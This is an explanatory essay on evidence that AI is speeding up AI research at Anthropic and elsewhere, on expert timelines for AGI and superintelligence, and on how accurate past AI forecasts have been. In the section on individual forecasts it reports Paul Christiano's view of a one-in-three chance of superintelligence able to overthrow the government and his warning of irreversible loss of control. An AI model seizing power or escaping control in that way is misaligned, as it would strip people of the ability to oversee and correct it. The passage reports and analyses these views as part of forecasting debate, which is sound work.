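If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates this speedup, starting from effective compute, which combines training compute with better algorithms.

Suppose a company's training compute quadruples every year, and better algorithms also quadruple what it gets from each unit of compute. Its effective compute then doubles four times a year, with two doublings from each source. Twice that pace would be eight doublings a year. If training compute still supplies two, software has to supply six instead of two, so software progress must be three times as fast.

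More generally, let c be the yearly doublings from training compute and s the yearly doublings from software before the acceleration. Software now has to supply 2(c + s) − c doublings, which is c + 2s. Dividing by s gives the required speed-up:

speed-up of software progress = 2 + c/s

If software used to supply twice as many doublings as compute did, c/s is 0.5 and the required speed-up is 2.5. If the two contributed equally, it is 3. Cotra puts the speed-up at about 2.5 to 3, in effect assuming that software had supplied at least half of the growth. If compute had supplied more than half, the speed-up would have to be greater than 3. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain, Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3 in the next step.

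That step converts software progress into labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so software progress is proportional to the square root of each. If compute for experiments grows only as it did before, the labour uplift has to be the square of the speed-up:

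| Speed-up of software progress | Labour uplift needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 9 |

These figures apply when the acceleration begins. After that, a company whose software progress is 2.5 times as fast uses up two and a half years' worth of easy ideas in one year, but has had only one year to hire people and buy chips. AI has to make up a growing shortfall to maintain the new pace. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra estimates an uplift of about 10, but says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

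An uplift of 10 means that Anthropic's researchers achieve as much as they would without AI if they could think, read, type and hold meetings ten times faster. This is usually a larger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because people in teams spend time coordinating, so ten people rarely do ten times as much useful work as one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

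Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's result. But people are not very good at judging how much a tool helps them, and other evidence gives lower figures. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated that AI tools had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, and forecast a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. The median estimate for speed was higher, a factor of 3. METR thought even these answers might be too high.

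Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated what this meant for research as a whole. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried gives an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone. Some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

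Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* concludes that Mythos is very unlikely to have quadrupled Anthropic employees' productivity.

Some of these figures are compatible. Kwa's is a minimum, and METR's survey covered the value of people's work as well as its speed. AI can help someone write ten reports in the time one used to take, but the extra nine may have little value. The survey also came months before Anthropic's autumn models. Redwood Research, however, was judging the same kind of uplift that Cotra calculates. If Redwood was right about Mythos, either later models helped far more or Cotra's figure of 10 is too high.

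### Could something else explain the acceleration?

Tadepalli suggests one reason the figure may be too high. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use chips to test ideas, and Cotra's calculation assumes that compute for these experiments stayed on its old trend. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments.

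If labour and compute for experiments both rise to 2.5 times what they would otherwise have been, software progress goes 2.5 times as fast. The labour uplift needed at the start is then 2.5 instead of 6.25, which is much closer to what METR's survey and Kwa's calculation suggest. With Greenblatt's weights, labour supplies 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Multiplying that 55% by METR's 80% makes AI responsible for 44% of the acceleration, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

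Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives that the company assigned extra chips to research, so a reliable figure for its research compute could overturn the argument. If Anthropic did so because AI had made the chips more useful, the increase would also be partly due to AI. The distinction between AI's help and extra chips still matters for future progress, because AI's help can grow whenever the models improve, but a company can move only a limited number of chips from other uses.

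In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation, that Anthropic may have been late in getting the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were then too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If AI-assisted research had then doubled the pace again, the best models overall should now be improving at about four times the original rate. They are not, and each company has sped up only once, by a factor of about two.

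This fits METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025, but it conflicts with METR's guess that AI is the main cause now. If Anthropic's models go on to improve at a roughly constant rate, as OpenAI's did after their progress sped up, nostalgebraist is probably right, or at least the feedback from AI is weak. If the rate keeps rising without a matching rise in compute, recursive self-improvement becomes the better explanation.

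### Google's evidence

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

Google and METR studied different companies, so both can be right. Anthropic may have had better models for research at the time, or may have reorganised its work around them sooner. But Google's result is evidence against the idea that automating some parts of AI research is enough to speed up the whole. The parts that still needed people may have limited the overall speed.

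### Can AI choose good experiments?

If AI can write most of the code, researchers' remaining advantage may be what they call research taste, the ability to pick worthwhile problems, design experiments and interpret results. Taste matters especially when chips are scarce, because a researcher who runs fewer useless experiments gets more out of the same hardware.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the second and third of these skills with eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or defending a model against hostile prompts. The model under test acted as the researcher. It could describe experiments, but only a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, could write and run the code. Each run had one high-end chip, 40 hours of computation and up to 120 hours of elapsed time.

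For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and limits. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn set a demanding standard by using the best human attempt on each task.

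The main measure is how much computation a model needs to reach a given score. A model that takes 20 hours where an expert takes 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has since doubled about every three months.

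Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration when they compared final scores and ignored how much computation each run had used. By that measure, the leading models' results relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two results are compatible because a model can become much quicker at matching an expert without getting much further than the expert does. Speed would greatly help a company with a long list of modest improvements to make, but a company that needed a new kind of algorithm might care more about how far its AI could get.

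TasteVal does not test the choice of research problem, which may be the hardest part of research taste. Its tasks also give quick feedback and are easy to score, unlike a decision to spend months of a company's computing power on an untested design. Its results are therefore compatible with METR's finding that AI could not yet contribute independently to the most important parts of training. The results also do not measure how much faster Anthropic or Google is working, because a model can have good judgement about experiments while a company's staff still make most of the decisions.

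Jaffe and Sherburn also put their faster trend into the AI Futures Model, which Lifland and others use for forecasting. The model's probability that improvements in research taste alone would be enough for runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that the three-month doubling time will last and that skill on eight small tasks carries over to research at the leading companies.

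## When do experts expect superintelligence?

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project gave a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI would outdo top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Six months earlier, the median expert on a large forecasting panel had in effect given about a 20% chance of a less demanding milestone by 2039. Some of this gap comes from differences in the forecasts' dates and question wording. The rest is real disagreement, much of it about whether AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else.

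Few surveys ask about superintelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts about it in 2012 and 2013, and they expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI in less than 30 years. Many later surveys stop at human-level AI, so anyone who wants a date for superintelligence has to guess how much longer it would take. That guess might range from a year, for someone who expects recursive self-improvement, to decades for someone who doesn't.

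### Surveys of AI researchers

In autumn 2023, the research project AI Impacts collected forecasts from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals during the previous year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their answers to two questions about human-level AI. AI Impacts asked 1,714 of the researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It asked 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

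If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job made up of those tasks, yet the researchers' date for an even chance of machines doing every job was 69 years later than their date for every task. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Researchers who gave a date for all occupations had to start with dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that might be among the last to be automated, most often one in computing or mathematics. Answering these questions first may have made full automation seem further away. Some researchers may also have considered physical work only in the question about occupations, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions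 were to consider only what was feasible.

The form of the answer mattered too. Half of the researchers gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that researchers asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task gave a median answer of 20 years away, while those asked for the chance of this within 20 years gave a median of 30%. Nobody knows which format produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

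Adamczewski also combined the answers on tasks and occupations, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The researchers disagreed widely. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. On whether machines could do every occupation by 2100, answers clustered near zero and near certainty. News reports that experts expected human-level AI in 2047 therefore described a consensus that did not exist. They also used the earlier of two available dates. Adamczewski found that people had quoted the result for tasks far more often than the result for occupations.

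A common worry about such surveys is that enthusiasts are more likely to reply. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Who answers still makes some difference, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to be able to do every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did.

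The researchers' views also changed quickly. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the year by which they gave AI an even chance of being able to do all tasks moved only from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The respondents had not seen any of the models released in 2025 or 2026.

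### What LEAP's experts forecast

The more recent Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

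LEAP asked its panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which they would expect this to happen if it did. LEAP defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, could outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

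This definition requires a lower level of performance than superintelligence, because outperforming nine out of ten professionals is easier than greatly exceeding the best. But it covers every such occupation, so a system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but gave poor psychotherapy would not qualify.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Supposing that they did, the median forecast gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get the overall chance for each date, we have to multiply by the 80%:

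- By 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- By 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- By 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

Experts' overall chance of AGI reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, so it would be wrong to quote 2050 as the 50% date. Superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by that year is about 40%.

The 20% is only a rough guide, because each median can come from a different person. Here are three invented panellists:

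| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2039, if before 2100 | By 2039 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| C | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 20%, but the median of the panellists' own overall forecasts is 12.5%. The two methods would have given the same result if the panellists most confident about AGI had also expected it soonest. Finding the panel's true median would require each panellist's answers to both questions.

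LEAP's figures are also forecasts of when experts will agree that a system qualifies, which could be some time after such a system exists. For instance, panellists might argue for years over whether a system outperforms most managers.

A related problem led to a dispute over an earlier LEAP question, which offered panellists several scenarios for AI in 2030. LEAP asked what share of panellists would eventually say that the rapid scenario was the closest match. In December, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the result as a plain probability, writing that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of that scenario. After criticism from the blogger titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute changed its report to state what the question had asked (see the comments on *Introducing LEAP*).

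The two statements can mean different things. One panellist might feel certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everybody calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23%, although the first thinks rapid progress has almost no chance. We therefore cannot work out from an average of such answers how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. The question about AGI is less ambiguous, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

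LEAP also asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance of Level 9, which includes agriculture, and an 11% chance of Level 10, which includes the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% chance of something close to transformative AI by 2040, well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may be that a few very high answers raise an average but not a median. Some experts may also think AI could transform society while still failing LEAP's test in a few occupations.

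### How the AI Futures Project moved its forecast into 2027

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts later and then earlier. Its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates forward. Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

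At the time, the group was extrapolating METR's time horizon until it reached the length that full automation seemed to require. They had to judge how fast the horizon was doubling and how long it had to become. Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, mostly because of new METR data. He also cut the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. With a four-month doubling time, this second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

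In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does. They had come to prefer forecasting from coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They extrapolate the uplift minus one, so a rise from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling and a rise from 2 to 3 as another. Their timelines shortened only slightly that month, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029.

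Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Within a week, all the members of the group who contributed to the update expected a SAR to arrive during 2027. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimates that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. (AI's 80% share of the rise from 1 to METR's central estimate of 1.9 gives nearly the same answer.) They then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways:

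| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
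| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software-only intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the results that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first four methods are simple extrapolations. They leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would bring the dates forward, but they assume that recent trends will not slow. The labour figures that staff report may also be too high. Davidson's model assumes that an intelligence explosion will happen, so it cannot support the claim that one will.

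The AI Futures Model instead simulates AI progress many times, with different assumptions about matters such as how much extra research effort helps. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those simulations, the median arrival of a SAR was only three months away.

That result needs a good deal of caution. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, so the filter keeps only a small set of unusual simulations, and the forecast depends on the details of those. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later, because most of the simulations that passed the first filter had a more sudden rise. The model may also have the wrong structure, since it gave what was observed such a low probability,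 and in that case filtering will not help much. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about where it had gone wrong, and their overall forecast is less extreme than February.

The methods' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them draw on METR's assessment or on figures from Anthropic, so a mistake about one company could move several of the dates at once. If the overall speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.24 (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.3), close to what Lifland and colleagues assume for May.

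Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that there will be no deliberate slowdown, but they want one. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement because they think companies are not on track to make a SAR safe. If companies took this advice and a SAR arrived years later than predicted, the delay would not show that the forecast was wrong.

### Forecasts by individuals

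The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was one of several other people who shortened their timelines that autumn. Earlier in 2026, he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030 and considers 2027 plausible. He changed his mind after watching AI progress in fields with checkable answers and thinking about what that implied for AI research. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and that automated research will then produce a great deal of progress in a single year. By superintelligence he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is a lower bar than greatly exceeding them.

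Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a substantial chance of an even earlier date. According to Dwarkesh Patel's summary of his view, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nothing slows development. Christiano had warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. That warning is hard to turn into a timeline, because even a 5% chance of such a disaster would be a meaningful risk.

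Cotra wrote in November that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Someone could accept this conditional claim and still think the acceleration will probably not compound for that long.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027 by default, when it is only a serious possibility. He also thinks many of them were catching up with evidence they should have acted on months before.

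In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
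| 1,714 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| 774 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050; 80% before 2100 |
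| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Roughly 40% by 2047; 80% before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR, with no deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), with no deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
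| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, with no slowdown | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | Expected by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
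| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

### Why the forecasts differ

Different definitions explain less of the gap than one might expect. TED-AI has to beat the top experts, whereas LEAP's AGI only has to beat nine professionals out of ten. That higher bar alone should make the forecasts for TED-AI later than LEAP's, but they are more than a decade earlier. LEAP also limits running costs and requires a majority verdict, which should make its forecasts later, but these conditions would have to add a very long delay to explain the whole difference.

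The date of the forecasts matters more, because LEAP's panellists answered nearly six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and before that autumn's mathematical results. The panel might now give much earlier dates, although its opinions have not always changed quickly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts who answered both times raised their forecasts of AI's importance by only 0.2 levels on LEAP's ten-level scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by about 0.4.

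The samples differ too. Grace and colleagues point out that expertise in AI does not make researchers experts in forecasting. The people with the shortest timelines have often spent years thinking about forecasts, but they are a small group who read and debate one another's work. Several of them also revised their views after reading the same METR report, so six such forecasts of superintelligence within a few years are much weaker evidence than six independent ones. Large surveys avoid that problem, but many respondents may have spent only minutes on the question.

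Experts in all of these groups disagree about bottlenecks. In one LEAP question, the most optimistic quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter expected 10% or less. Faster AI research would not settle that disagreement, because the outcome also depends on laboratories, trials and regulators.

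### The case for longer timelines

Many people who expect superintelligence to take longer accept that AI is speeding up AI research but doubt that the speed-up will carry over to everything else. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes this argument against the AI Futures Project, whose model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to an AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) as one more milestone in AI research. But a company may also need data from other fields, which a better AI researcher cannot produce just by writing it.

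A developer training a model to negotiate mergers has few records of what negotiators said in private, and may wait years to find out whether a merger was a good idea. Having a thousand times more AI researchers would not shorten that wait.

METR studied only AI's contribution to AI research, so its findings provide no evidence about this bottleneck. Tadepalli concludes that METR's report gives people who already expected progress to stall before superintelligence no reason to change their minds. That seems right about progress after a SAR, but the report should still make them expect a SAR sooner. Tadepalli finds the bottleneck plausible but is undecided about how serious it is.

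People with shorter timelines answer that a SAR could help remove the bottleneck. Mowshowitz expects it to lead quickly to TED-AI, because its owner would use it to build better systems. Humans learn to negotiate from far less data than current models use, which shows that better learning methods are possible. If the bottleneck is mainly a lack of good algorithms, a SAR is well suited to finding them. If it is a lack of real-world feedback, progress will depend on how fast companies can collect that feedback.

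Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, doubts that AI research itself will change as much as others expect. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run AI training across many chips. Lambert thinks researchers at the leading companies expect AI to surpass them at their own jobs because they see this improvement every day. But Lambert does not think better engineering will make the models "dramatically different in nature". It makes experiments much easier for anyone to run, but good ideas then become the scarce resource.

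This argument is strongest if models stay poor at coming up with ideas. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments efficiently in *TasteVal*, which weakens the argument somewhat, but the test did not cover the choice of research problem. Good ideas might also matter less if experiments become cheap enough for a company to test a great many mediocre ideas.

Another reason for doubt is the experience of people who use AI at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel responds to a reader who uses AI daily in his job and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel partly sympathizes. He has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive, and he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. New employees gradually learn which colleague to ask and which client hates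 surprises, and a model that cannot do this may disappoint its users even if it scores well on tests.

Patel's forecast is compatible with this complaint because he expects AI research to be automated first, and he expects the resulting progress to fill such gaps. The reader's experience is therefore good evidence about what AI can do in most offices today, but weaker evidence about what it will be able to do in 2030. It would be stronger evidence about the future if AI companies automated most of their research and their models still failed to learn on the job.

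Even Erdil, who has one of the later medians, predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Patel says he and Kokotajlo agreed that a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 was not hugely different from a chance of over 50%, and that either was high enough to require a serious plan.

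## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

For decades, most famous forecasts about AI gave dates that were too early. Since about 2021, forecasts of what AI can do have more often given dates that were too late, while forecasts of its effects on society have been more mixed in accuracy.

### Forecasts that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in 1985 no machine could hold an ordinary conversation or tidy a room. Seeing and walking had turned out to be much harder to program than logic, though people find them easier. The programs of Simon's day could already prove theorems in logic and play board games, so it was natural to expect that they would soon do things people find easier. Someone who infers from AI's recent mathematical results that it will soon do everything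 else could be making the same mistake.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this as a miss. Programs learned to spot many abnormalities on scans, but radiologists also advise on which scan a patient needs, discuss the results with surgeons and take legal responsibility for their reports. Hinton was too confident about what the programs would be able to do, and he made a larger mistake in assuming that success at one task would end the profession. He later said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

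The first obstacle for self-driving cars was technical ability. Google's Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would have access to them within five years. Elon Musk promised a drive from Los Angeles to New York without human help by the end of 2017, and then a million robotaxis in 2020. Cars could already handle most roads in good conditions, but human drivers in America travel very roughly 80 million miles per death, and no demonstration covers enough miles to show that a car is that safe. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. After that, the obstacle was getting the cars into wider use, because Waymo had to buy cars, map streets and satisfy regulators city by city.

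By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts. The only one that had come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Hinton's forecast and forecasts for 2025 by Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Five is a very small sample, and the site picks the "loudest" forecasts, which are probably bolder than most.

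Marking forecasts as hits or misses also hides how late they were. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The misses were more often wrong about timing than about direction. In 2023 it predicted that within a year someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model. The forecast missed its deadline but came true soon afterwards, so a government that had started preparing for such a model in 2023 would not have wasted its time.

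### Forecasts that came too late

The machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran contests between 2021 and 2023 to forecast AI's scores on benchmarks, and AI improved faster than most of the forecasts predicted. Later accounts disagree about who did worst. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and still underestimated it in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did.

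In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the pattern had continued. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. The table gives the main results. In it, annualised revenue is a company's current rate of income projected over a full year.

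| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

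Todd had expected faster progress than most panellists on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so the typical forecasts missed by even more. Results stayed within the range Todd gave for three of his five formal forecasts, but in the other two he predicted much slower progress than occurred. One of the three, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, may still turn out too high.

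Experts' forecast of AI's score on hard programming problems was too low, but the test was too small to measure AI's ability precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost immediately, five years earlier than expected. According to a note below the post, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that at least one model could solve. With so few problems, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

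Todd found that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. His rule of thumb is that whatever they expected within six months took six to 18 months. His assessment of leaders is more favorable than AI Forecast Ledger's, partly because he treats a forecast that comes true a year late as nearly right, while the Ledger counts it as wrong. It is also less rigorous than the rest of his scoring, since leaders make many loose statements and there is no agreed list of which ones to count.

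### The problem that AI was supposed to solve in 2054

The largest error was in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing problem of this kind, and Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, AI solved one of the seven, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

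The researchers had not moved their predicted date closer as AI improved. In the previous survey, a year earlier, respondents had put such a result 27 years away, or around 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

Other groups gave earlier dates, but these were still much too late. In November 2024, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected an AI working independently to settle a Millennium Prize problem in 2039, according to the related questions listed on Metaculus' *AI solves Millennium Problem before July 2025*. That question also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which can add years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance of a solution by 2040, even counting cases where AI only gave substantial help. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Google's former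 chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted the result. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

A single surprise cannot show that a probability was wrong, since things with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14. Todd still calls his estimate "woefully off" and attributes it to having expected a wider gap between difficult problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

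### Why the forecasts were too low

AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new ones, but the faster pace continued.

Splitting the difference between two exponential trends can produce a large error. Suppose a quantity that had been doubling every seven months now seems to be doubling every four. Over 18 months it would grow about 6-fold at the old pace and about 23-fold at the new one. A forecaster who compromised on 5.5 months would expect about 10-fold growth, less than half the actual growth if the new pace continued. Compromising would still have been a reasonable way to handle a short run of unusual data, and in a different year it might have given the right answer.

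Todd's other mistake was to read benchmark scores on a linear scale. A rise from 2% to 4% is only two points, but it doubles the score. If the score keeps doubling, the next step after 10% is 20%, not 12%. Early scores therefore look almost flat just before they rise steeply.

Scores can't keep doubling, because they stop at 100%, but the odds of a correct answer can. These odds are the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025, so the odds grew from about 0.02 to 0.67. Nine months later, the score was 94%. It would have been about 90% if the odds had kept multiplying at the same rate, and about 69% if the score had kept rising by the same number of points each month.

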